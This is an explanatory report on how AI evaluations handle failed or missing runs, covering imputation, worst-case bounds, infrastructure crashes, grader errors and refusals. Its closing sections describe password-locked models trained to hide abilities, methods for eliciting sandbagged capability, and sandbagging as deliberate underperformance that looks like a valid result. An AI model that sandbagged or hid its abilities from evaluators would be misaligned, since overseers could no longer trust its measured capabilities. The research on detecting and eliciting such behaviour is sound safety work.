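If a model has no score at all on a benchmark, the evaluator can't use its results on easier tasks from the same benchmark. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) address this problem for rankings in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*. They wanted an alternative to the two usual responses, discarding the systems with missing scores or ignoring the benchmarks where scores were missing.

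One method replaces scores with ranks and considers every complete ranking that agrees with the incomplete one. Suppose system A beats system B on a benchmark that nobody ran on system C. C could come first, second or last, which gives three complete rankings. A is ahead of C in two of them and B is ahead of C in one, so the method gives A a two-thirds chance of beating C and B a one-third chance. If two systems both lack a score, each has a 50% chance of beating the other.

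Himmi and colleagues then add up these chances over all benchmarks, which is a form of the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Suppose that on a second benchmark all three systems have scores, and C beats A, which beats B. If each system gets a point for every rival it beats, or the corresponding fraction when the result is uncertain, the totals are:

| System | First benchmark (C missing) | Second benchmark | Total |
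|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

C comes first overall. If a missing score counted as last place, A would have three points and C two, so A would win.

When there are many systems, listing all compatible rankings is impossible because the number of rankings grows factorially. Himmi and colleagues derived formulas that give the same chances directly, and found their method more robust than existing ones on a collection of more than 131 million scores. The method can also use results for individual questions if they are available.

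However, the method always gives a system an average place on any benchmark where it has no score. In the example, C's win on the second benchmark has no effect on the points it gets for the first. A missing score therefore costs a strong system points and gives a weak one extra points. A developer who expects a below-average result can improve the system's rank by not publishing that result.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates a single capability number for each AI model from whatever benchmark scores exist, so a model doesn't need to have taken every benchmark. It treats each benchmark much as an item response model treats a task, with its own difficulty and slope. A high score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one. But if a developer publishes results only where its model does better than its general ability would suggest, the estimate will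 be too high.

### Missing human ratings

Sometimes a run works properly but has no result because nobody scored it. For example, developers often ask people to rate conversations with an AI model and receive ratings for only some of them. *Doubly robust estimation* combines two ways of handling the missing ratings. One predicts them from what is known about the conversations. The other estimates how likely each conversation was to be rated, and gives more weight to rated conversations of a kind that people seldom rate.

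Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted rating of conversation $i$, $\pi_i$ the estimated chance that someone rates it, and $r_i$ a marker that is 1 if someone did and 0 otherwise. With $n$ conversations, the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat y_i+\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\right].$$

The formula starts with the prediction for every conversation. It then adds the prediction error for each conversation that has an actual rating $y_i$, scaled up to account for similar conversations without a rating.

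Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long conversations. People rated 40 of the short ones and approved of 32 (80%), but rated only ten of the long ones and approved of four (40%). The approval rate among rated conversations is 72%. If the unrated conversations are like the rated ones of the same length, the rate for all 100 is 60%. The table shows what the estimator gives when each of its two parts is right or wrong.

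| Predicted approval | Estimated chance of a rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80% short, 40% long) | Right (80% short, 20% long) | 60% |
| Wrong (70% for all) | Right | 60% |
| Right | Wrong (50% for all) | 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 72% |

Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is correct as long as one of its two parts is right. *Handling Missing Responses Under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the conversations aren't independent. Several questions from the same user may be closely related, so 100 ratings from ten users contain less information than 100 ratings from 100 users. Zeng and colleagues worked out the estimator's properties for this case and tested them in simulations and on real ratings of conversation quality. They conclude that valid estimates of uncertainty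 have to account for the grouping.

An evaluator could use the same estimator for crashed runs, with the crash rate in each domain as the second part. Like simple weighting by domain, it wouldn't help if runs that were going to fail crashed more often than others in the same domain.

### Zeros in a failure detector

Few studies directly compare zero-filling with imputation on AI systems. One is by Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), who describe *DAAF*, a system from the Chinese company Tencent that diagnoses failed agent runs and picks a repair. Part of DAAF estimates whether a run has failed, using signals such as tool error messages, user complaints, and disagreement between repeated runs. Some of these signals are often unavailable. For instance, disagreement can't be measured if an agent ran only once.

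Yuan and colleagues handled unavailable signals in three ways. They recorded them as zero, replaced them with the average value seen in training, or marked them with a flag that lets the detector learn what a missing signal implies. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

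| Treatment of unavailable signals | AUROC, 114 test tasks | AUROC, balanced set of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Average from training | 56.1% | 73.9% |
| Explicit flag | 56.1% | 73.9% |

When missing values were filled in with zeros, the detector did no better than guessing. A zero in this system means that a signal was checked and showed no sign of failure, so a missing complaint counted as evidence that the run had gone well.

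The flags did no better than the training average, so Yuan and colleagues claim only that a detector should distinguish missing evidence from an observed zero, not that flags are the best way to do so. Even that claim is based on limited data. The test tasks included only 31 successful runs, so an AUROC of 56% is hard to tell apart from guessing. The larger difference comes from the balanced set, which the researchers had also used to choose and calibrate their system. The experiment also tested only the detection of failures, so it doesn't show that imputing capability scores would make them more accurate.

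### What valid runs cannot reveal

The main objection to imputation is that it relies on an assumption about the failed runs that can't be tested with data from the valid ones. In the ten-task example, a faulty machine may have stopped the four hard runs at random, in which case 21% is a reasonable estimate for each. Or the AI model may have crashed the machine with commands it wrote when it was stuck, in which case it would probably have failed all four. The recorded results and the imputed score are the same in both cases.

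Robitzsch's comparison of statistical models on the PISA data estimates how missing answers depend on correctness, but the estimate relies on the assumed shapes of the formulas and of the distribution of ability. If those assumptions are wrong, the best-fitting value of $k$ can be wrong too. The shapes are harder to check in AI evaluations, because 20 or 30 AI models provide much less information about them than the thousands of pupils in a school study.

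Supporters of imputation reply that zero-filling and exclusion also rest on assumptions about $q$ that nobody can verify from the valid runs. Imputation at least uses what the evaluator knows about difficulty, and its assumption is a formula that others can change, for instance by trying several values of $k$ in a *sensitivity analysis*.

Part of the method can also be tested. An evaluator can hide some valid results on hard tasks, predict them from the easy ones, and compare. This shows whether the Rasch formula predicts well for that benchmark, but it doesn't test $k$, because the hidden runs didn't fail. To learn about $k$, the evaluator has to obtain results for some of the failed runs, and a random sample may be enough. Suppose a larger benchmark has 400 crashed runs for which the item response model predicts a success rate of 21%, while the valid runs succeeded 67% of the time. The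 evaluator reruns 20 of the 400, chosen at random, and four succeed. The success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. This is consistent with the prediction, but not with the 0% assumed in zero-filling or the 67% assumed in exclusion.

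## The view that the result should be reported as a range

When nobody can repeat the failed runs, zero-filling, exclusion and imputation all require evaluators to assume a value for $q$, the would-be success rate of those runs. Supporters of ranges object that readers can't see this assumption in a single number. They want evaluators to report every score that the evidence allows.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for this approach since the late 1980s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact findings that rest on assumptions nobody can support. One of his main examples is the assumption that missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, which he thinks is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

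### From all failures to all successes

Manski's starting point is to assume nothing about the missing results. The evaluator fills every gap with a failure, calculates the score, then fills every gap with a success and calculates it again. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with 20 failed runs, this gives 48% and 68%. With $m$ for the missing share and $p$ for the success rate of the valid runs, the full rate $R$ must satisfy

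$$(1-m)p \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-m)p+m.$$

These limits are called *worst-case bounds*. The lower bound is the zero-filled score, and the upper bound is the score if every missing run gets full credit. The two bounds always differ by $m$.

Running more tasks doesn't bring the bounds closer together. If a fifth of all runs fail, a benchmark of 10,000 tasks has 2,000 unknown results and a range 20 percentage points wide. Econometricians call this an *identification problem*, which remains however much data of the same kind they collect. They distinguish it from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

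When few results are missing, a bound can show that they hardly matter. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which estimates how difficult test prompts are for language models, calculated the most that answers cut off at the token limit could have shifted each model's results in each category. The maximum was below four percentage points in all but one case, which was less than the noise in the difficulty estimates. The exception was a Qwen model whose results could have shifted by ten points because it fell into endless loops of accent marks under adversarial prompts. The paper treats those loops as a failure of the model, since a larger token budget wouldn't have helped.

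### Adding sampling error

If the 100 tasks stand for a wider set of similar tasks, the result also has sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty for election polls, where people who don't respond play the part of failed runs. They report the midpoint of the worst-case range and calculate its largest possible mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The square root of that figure is the *total margin of error*. With $n$ valid runs it is

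$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-m)^2}{n}+m^2}.$$

The first term under the root comes from sampling and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from the missing results and doesn't depend on $n$.

In the 100-task example, the midpoint is 58% and the total margin of error is 11.0 points. Adding 900 tasks with the same failure rate would reduce that margin only to 10.1 points. Recovering ten of the 20 failed runs would help more, reducing it to 6.9 points.

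This margin is comparable to a standard error, so it is narrower than the 95% interval readers may expect. To get a 95% range, the evaluator can extend each worst-case bound by its own sampling error. The range of 48% to 68% then becomes about 38% to 77%.

The midpoint of the range keeps the largest possible error small, but reporting it amounts to assuming that half of the missing runs would have succeeded. That would raise a weak model's score whenever its runs crashed, so the midpoint is a poor basis for ranking models.

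### How assumptions narrow the range

Dominitz and Manski apply their method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, to which about 1.4% of the voters contacted responded. By the usual method, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the support for the two main candidates, and the total margin of error would be 1.3 points if non-response were random. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result is 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. If between 30% and 70% of the non-respondents supported Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If their support for him was between zero and ten points lower than the respondents' support, the estimate is 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points.

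Each step makes the result more precise and easier to dispute. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. In the 100-task example, the evaluator could choose among these:

| Assumption about the 20 missing runs | Possible values of $q$ | Range for the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 48% to 68% |
| No more likely to succeed than the valid runs | 0 to 0.6 | 48% to 60% |
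| Within 20 points of the valid runs | 0.4 to 0.8 | 56% to 64% |
| Exactly as likely to succeed as the valid runs | 0.6 | 60% |

If a server rejected the requests before the model processed them, the last row may be reasonable. For timeouts, such as those of o3 at high effort, the second row is easier to defend.

Combining several incomplete sets of results can also narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' chances of survival lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%, limits that come from the two wider ranges. An evaluator could do the same with one model run on the same tasks through three hosting providers, if the providers served it identically. If the ranges failed to overlap by more than sampling error could explain, that assumption would be wrong.

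### Shifting the predicted odds

Evaluators who have fitted a statistical model can calculate how the score would change if the missing runs would have gone better or worse than the model predicted. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, a study of a tuberculosis and HIV survey, describes the usual method, called *delta adjustment*. The analyst adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the predicted log-odds of each missing outcome. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and using them keeps every adjusted chance between 0% and 100%. The analyst then fills in the missing outcomes from the adjusted predictions and repeats the process for a range of values of $\delta$.

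In the ten-task example from the Rasch model, an AI model solved four of six easy tasks and crashed on four hard ones, each with a predicted 21% chance of success. Keeping its estimated ability fixed, the shifts have these effects:

| Shift $\delta$ | Chance on each hard task | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 0% | 40% |
| −1 | 9% | 44% |
| 0 | 21% | 48.5% |
| +1 | 42% | 57% |
| All four succeed | 100% | 80% |

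The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds, which the score approaches as the shift becomes very large in either direction.

The shift is closely related to $k$ in Robitzsch's formula, which compares how readily would-be successes and would-be failures go missing. The formula multiplies the odds of success by $k$, and this adds $\ln k$ to the log-odds, so

$$\delta=\ln k.$$

A shift of −1 therefore means that would-be successes were about 37% as likely to crash as would-be failures, and a shift of +1 means that they were 2.7 times as likely. This translation helps because an engineer who knows why the runs crashed may have a view about $k$ but is unlikely to have one about log-odds.

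### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is the shift at which a conclusion reverses. Suppose a company will restrict the model in the ten-task example if it scores at least 50%. With no shift, the score is 48.5%, just below the threshold. The score reaches 50% at a shift of only 0.21, which means that would-be successes were 1.23 times as likely to crash as would-be failures. Few people could rule out a difference that small. With a threshold of 70%, the tipping point is a shift of 2.4, and would-be successes would have to be 11 times as likely to crash as would-be failures.

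The second conclusion is less safe than it looks, because these figures treat the model's ability as known. If its ability is at the top of the 95% interval, its chance of success on a hard task is already 60% before any shift. The score then reaches 70% at a shift of about 0.7, where would-be successes are twice as likely to crash. A tipping point calculated only from the best estimate can therefore make a conclusion look much more robust than it is.

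Different kinds of missing results may need different shifts. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* estimates the relation between gender and IQ at age 15 from data in which some children lacked IQ scores at age 8 and others at age 15. It tries 25 combinations of two shifts, one for each age. Changing the shift for age 8 made almost no difference to the estimate, while the largest shift for age 15 nearly halved it. An evaluator could likewise use separate shifts for timeouts and refusals to learn which to investigate first. In a comparison of two AI models, each model needs its own shift because their runs may have failed for different reasons.

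*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* points out that tipping points are useful when nobody can say in advance which shifts are plausible. Somebody still has to decide whether the tipping point is plausible. For questionnaires about patients' health, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference in score that matters, ideally one established for that questionnaire. AI evaluation has no such standard, but an evaluator can at least ask people who know the infrastructure for a plausible range before they learn the tipping point, so that their preferred answer doesn't influence their judgement.

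### Two studies that set the rule in advance

Two studies from late 2026 committed to worst-case rules for missing answers before their main runs. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far language models change a probability estimate when they receive new information, and whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one alters that change. If an answer was still missing after a retry, the plan called for an additional analysis that gave it the value least favourable to the conclusion. Two of the first three models tested had no missing answers. The third, OLMo-2, lacked 3 of 2,600, and both affected conclusions held in the additional analysis. One was that asking for five estimates reduced the model's average change by 13.7 points, far more than three answers could offset.

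*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), also by Jhang, was a harder test. It examined whether asking for several estimates reduces familiar errors of judgement, such as hindsight bias. Of 22,212 planned answers in its main stage, 21 were missing. When Jhang used only complete items, 12 of 45 planned tests showed an effect, and 11 of those 12 still showed one when Jhang replaced the missing answers with worst-case values of 0 or 100.

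The effect that disappeared was in a hindsight test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort. Using the 89 complete items, Jhang estimated it at 1.64 points, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.24. Including the one incomplete item at its worst-case values reduced the estimate to 1.14 and widened the interval to −0.79 to 3.18, which includes zero. The largest effect in the study, on gpt-oss-120b, only fell from 10.7 to 10.0 points. A tiny share of missing answers can therefore make a small effect disappear, and applying the rule showed this without anyone having to guess the missing answers.

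Both studies measure how a model's estimates change, not whether it can complete a task. Only about one answer in a thousand was missing in OLMo-2's runs and in the main stage of the second study. Worst-case bounds are much wider, and so harder to accept, when a benchmark loses a quarter of its runs, as Terminal-Bench did.

### When the range is too wide

The range can be too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that non-response could cause in a survey. Manski recounts that Cochran later played the idea down because the calculated errors were so large. The same problem arises in the reworded run of *The LALA Benchmark*, where 35.5% of Ministral Reasoning's answers are missing and its score could be anywhere from 19% to 55%.

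Missing results make a comparison between two models more uncertain than either model's score, because the missing shares of both models add up. If two models have each lost 10% of their runs, one is certainly ahead only if its zero-filled score is more than ten points higher. Six points separated first place from sixth in the version of Artificial Analysis' index described earlier, so worst-case ranges of that width couldn't rank those models. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar criticism about medical and social research, where worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero. It adds that the method fails when outcomes have no upper or lower limit. Jhang left one experiment out of the worst-case analysis because the models were estimating quantities with no maximum.

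Manski replies that the width of the range is a fact about the evidence. If the score could be anywhere from 19% to 55% depending on the failed runs, the evaluation hasn't established how good the model is, and reporting a single figure such as 19% or 30% doesn't change that. To narrow the range, the evaluator can make a stronger assumption and defend it, or recover some of the missing results. This reply is convincing as long as the evaluator reports what the range still rules out. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) criticises the older habit of treating a quantity as either exactly known or not known at all.

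A range can leave some conclusions intact. Qin and Tong calculated AgentDojo's results in five ways, three of which they considered disputed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini changed places in two of the five, but Claude 3.5 was the hardest to hijack in all of them, with attackers succeeding in between 1.1% and 3.8% of cases. Their range comes from different scoring rules rather than unknown results, but worst-case bounds can be read in the same way, by checking which comparisons hold throughout. (METR also avoided committing itself to one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and published three estimates.)

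Some decisions don't need a narrow range either. Manski recommends the *minimax-regret* rule, which picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. For example, a model's range might be 48% to 68%, with a danger threshold of 50%. If releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the worst shortfall is ten units for release and one for restriction, so the developer should restrict the model. Under this rule, missing results count against the developer in a safety test, which gives it a reason to repair them, whereas zero-filling gives it a reason to leave them missing.

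Bounds published alone can also leave out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that two data sets can produce the same bounds even when one contains much stronger evidence of an effect. In the 100-task example, the range is 48% to 68% whether the 20 failures were server errors spread evenly over the benchmark or timeouts on its 20 hardest tasks. The best estimate would be near 60% in the first case and probably much closer to 48% in the second. An evaluator can show this difference by reporting an estimate, and the assumption behind it, alongside the range.

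## Would the failed runs have succeeded?

The best estimate within such a range depends on $q$, the rate at which the failed runs would have succeeded. Few evaluators have measured $q$ directly, but experiments and audits give some idea of it for several kinds of failure.

### Containers that run out of memory

The most useful experiment on infrastructure failures is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for the task, but killed it as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. The provider behind the leaderboard lets containers exceed the recommendation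 temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold at six resource levels. The lowest level (1x) strictly enforced the recommended amounts, and the highest had no cap.

| Resource level | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

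Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points. The score would have risen by the same amount if all the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, but the actual change was within the noise. Anthropic concluded that most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, which would make $q$ low. It reports seeing agents in the data that explored and hit the limit without ever having been on the way to a correct solution.

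The scores alone can't show this, because noise could hide a large $q$. If the rescued runs account for the whole rise of about two points, $q$ is roughly 2/3.7, or 0.54. A p-value of 0.40 for a two-point difference implies a standard error of a little over two points, assuming an ordinary two-sided test. The 95% interval for the change is then about −3 to +7 points, which is compatible with every $q$ from 0 to 1. Anthropic's inspection of the runs is therefore better evidence than the unchanged score, although Anthropic doesn't report how many runs looked hopeless.

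Measuring $q$ by comparing total scores also takes many runs. Anthropic would have needed more than ten times as many runs as it had for an 80% chance of telling a $q$ of 0.5 from a $q$ of zero. Rerunning only the crashed runs with more memory would take far fewer.

Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from runs that had not crashed at 3x. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra memory let agents install large packages, start expensive processes and run test suites that would not have fitted before. The remaining two points or so could be chance, given the standard error, but success rates improved markedly on a few tasks that need a lot of memory, such as compiling the C compiler CompCert, which makes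 this explanation more convincing. The uncapped score is not a good estimate of what the model would have scored at 3x without crashes, because removing the cap made the test easier.

Another task, fitting a type of statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows why $q$ can be hard to define. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others avoid the problem by doing the mathematics with Python's standard library. A crashed run might have succeeded with more memory, or in the same container if the agent had used the standard library. If the memory limit is part of the setting, the crash is a valid failure and there is no $q$ to estimate.

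Evaluators differ on which failures they attribute to infrastructure and which to the model. Anthropic counts containers killed for using too much memory as infrastructure errors. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 physics research tasks, counts a run that exhausts its memory as the model's failure. It repeats only runs that end for reasons such as a lost machine or a provider error that persists after retries.

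The effect of memory also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, Anthropic found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

### Rejected requests and exhausted limits

For rate limits, $q$ should be close to $p$, the success rate of the valid runs, because a provider rejects requests when too many arrive, regardless of the question. Epoch AI counted these errors as failures in its test of providers. Reading those scores as a measure of the model's ability means assuming that $q$ is zero. That is especially implausible on GPQA-Diamond, where a random guess among the four options would be right a quarter of the time.

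The argument doesn't cover answers that a provider cuts off too early. Early cutoffs mostly affect questions on which the model reasons at length, and o3's results on ARC-AGI suggest that these tend to be the harder ones. For these questions, $q$ is probably below $p$. Epoch AI found that GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and it dropped providers with lower limits from that comparison. A higher limit wouldn't help a model that repeats itself until it reaches the limit, though a second attempt might avoid the loop.

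An evaluator can estimate $q$ for a faulty provider by running the same model through one that works. If the working provider gives a score of $R$, then

$$q = \frac{R-(1-m)p}{m}.$$

Suppose the model succeeds in 75% of runs with the working provider, while the faulty one loses 10% of its runs and the model succeeds in 76% of the rest. The formula then gives a $q$ of 0.66. But because it divides by $m$, an error of one percentage point in $R$ changes $q$ by 0.1. The method also assumes that both providers otherwise serve the model equally well, but Epoch AI found that scores differed between providers for every model it tested, and that newer models had more problems than established ones.

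As infrastructure improves, other kinds of failure make up more of the missing results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set resources, which was to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose limits that didn't affect the scores. Each task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceed the output limit, and for these there is less reason to think that $q$ is close to $p$.

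Claude Sonnet 5 often hit the output limit. Its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers think a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens might help, but they had not turned it on. Until someone tries it, we don't know whether the model was close to a solution when its output was cut off or was no longer making progress.

Two tasks were also removed because of refusals. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but the benchmark no longer provides any evidence on whether the models could do those tasks.

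### Correct work that the grader rejected

Some runs marked as failures had succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs marked as failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software. Two language models each labelled every run. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the labels differed and 30 on which they agreed.

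They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected its work. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. One of these required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Only the 16 rejected solutions can be credited without a new run. If a benchmark had a 40% pass rate and the same share of its failures (10.7%) were wrongly rejected solutions, correcting those verdicts would raise the pass rate by about six percentage points.

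The rate of wrong verdicts varied widely between benchmarks. On WebArena, the grader had wrongly rejected five of 23 failed runs, while on WorkArena the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24. An evaluator therefore can't apply this study's average to a different benchmark.

Graders that look for particular words can reject an answer over its phrasing. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) tests whether agents behave like careful research interns. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to change an accuracy figure from 0.71 to 0.85 because the higher number fits the hypothesis. The agent should leave the data alone and write a refusal. Kimi K2.6 did both. It wrote in its response file that it "did not make this change" and that altering measured data is scientific misconduct. It failed because the file contained none of the phrases on the grader's list, such as "cannot",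 "refuse" and "not change".

A second example from the same benchmark is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the cause of a software fault, but its answer broke off before it addressed the team's mistaken theories or proposed a fix. It would probably have got the missing parts right too, but the grader had no text to check. Wang and colleagues also report that failed runs passed an average of 52% to 66% of the individual checks, depending on the agent. These averages don't estimate $q$, because an agent can pass most of the checks and still make a critical mistake.

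*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest error rate. Physicists reviewed six benchmarks to separate the models' errors from those of graders and question writers. On the three benchmarks that use publicly available questions, only four of 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference solution was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

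For these three benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt. Broken questions are especially likely to be among them, so the result doesn't mean that 97% of all failures on physics benchmarks are spurious. Different parts of the study also support different conclusions about $q$.

After the audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model averaged about 96 accepted answers per attempt at the whole set before the audit and 91 afterwards, so the smaller question set can account for the entire rise. Because the physicists had again reviewed only questions the model always missed, flawed questions stayed in if the model happened to give the expected answer.

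The evidence is better for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory. The physicists kept 49 questions and repaired 29 of them, for example by adding a missing assumption. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 30 accepted answers before the repairs and 43 afterwards, so it recovered roughly 12 of the 20 it had missed. This puts $q$ at around 0.6 for all failures on that benchmark, provided the repairs didn't make the questions easier, and Ansari and colleagues say they didn't.

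You et al. provide a useful check on this kind of review. They asked the physicists who had written the FrontierPhysics tasks to study the 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, and a team of reviewers checked the physicists' findings. Only 25 runs had passed. The physicists judged that nine of the 143 failures (6%) should have passed, which would raise the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The researchers then repaired the faulty tasks, reran or regraded the affected runs, and measured a pass rate of 19.6%, a difference of one run from the physicists' estimate. The totals could be this close even if different runs passed, but the agreement suggests that experts can judge quite accurately which failures are spurious.

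These audits mainly checked recorded failures for successes. A grader can also accept bad work, so correcting only its mistaken rejections raises scores, just as rerunning only failures does. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their sample how many recorded successes were wrong.

### Models that refused or gave up

When a model refuses, there is no finished work to regrade. The UK AI Security Institute's review of cybersecurity transcripts shows how common refusals can be, but not whether those runs would have succeeded without them. Like B4, the model that kept apologising, B5 ran into safeguards. A standard refusal phrase appeared in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. Yet B5, its developer's newest model, tied with one other model for the best result in the test, solving 55% of the tasks at least once.

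The effect of refusals on that measure depends on how they are distributed across tasks, because a model needs to succeed only once in ten attempts. A model that solves a task in 20% of the attempts in which it engages has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten such attempts, and a 79% chance in seven. If refusals are spread evenly over tasks of this difficulty, losing 30% of the attempts therefore lowers the average score by about ten points. If the model instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it has no chance of solving them, and the average falls by about 27 points.

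The Institute also looked more closely at ten tasks that no model had solved. On seven of them, B4 hardly used the command line or Python, probably because it kept submitting its apology. Since none of the other eight models solved these tasks, B4 would probably have failed most of them even if it had tried. But the Institute chose these ten because they were unsolved, so they don't show whether B4's other refusals fell on easier tasks. Comparing B4's refusals with other models' results on every task would help answer that.

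Other models tried and then gave up. On the ten unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained a claim that the task couldn't be solved, a request for more information, or instructions for the user. $q$ is probably lower for these runs than for immediate refusals, since the model had already tried and got stuck.

The Institute thought B4 might have had a much higher pass rate without the refusals. But it didn't rerun any of these attempts, and its data don't show which problems would disappear with a different prompt, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) or another scaffold. Even if fine-tuning removes the refusals, as METR expects, the model can still fail the tasks, so $q$ may be well below one.

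### Recovering ability that researchers had hidden

Researchers can test elicitation better when they have hidden an ability on purpose, because they know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. For the programming task, for instance, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

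Fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains less information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. This supports METR's practice of removing refusals on development tasks before the test, since the effect may carry over to new tasks.

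Recovery was less complete when the examples were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but worse than they did with the password. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, even training on good examples left a large gap. The researchers suspect that the original model had gained some of its skill through reinforcement learning, which supervised training on examples couldn't match. When they had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, as long as the examples weren't too bad.

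An evaluator may not have good examples to fine-tune a model on. Greenblatt and colleagues could take theirs from GPT-4 or from known answers, but there are no such examples when testing whether a model can do something no person can do. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable in that case.

An ability is also easier to recover if the researchers didn't hide it well. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that prompting and further training easily recover the hidden ability in earlier models of this kind. Success with such a model may therefore be due more to poor hiding than to a good method. The paper describes newer test models with additional training stages, one of which makes them more resistant to prompting and another to further training. It also requires that the hidden ability still be present after this training, because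 otherwise a failed attempt to recover it might only mean that there was nothing left to recover.

Another paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), uses a model whose internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is absent. This is meant to make the ability harder to recover. Starting the model's reply for it, a technique called *prefilling*, partly restores the suppressed ability without any examples or training.

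How much of a hidden ability elicitation recovers therefore depends on how the ability was hidden and what the evaluator has to work with. Ordinary refusals probably resemble the weaker locks, since Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can train the model on good examples therefore has some reason to expect it to perform close to its real ability afterward. An evaluator who can only change the prompt has less reason to expect this, especially if the model resists.

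### Deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately performs below its ability is *sandbagging*. This is a harder problem than refusal because the run produces a wrong answer that looks like a valid result. No result is missing, so there is nothing for a statistical model to impute.

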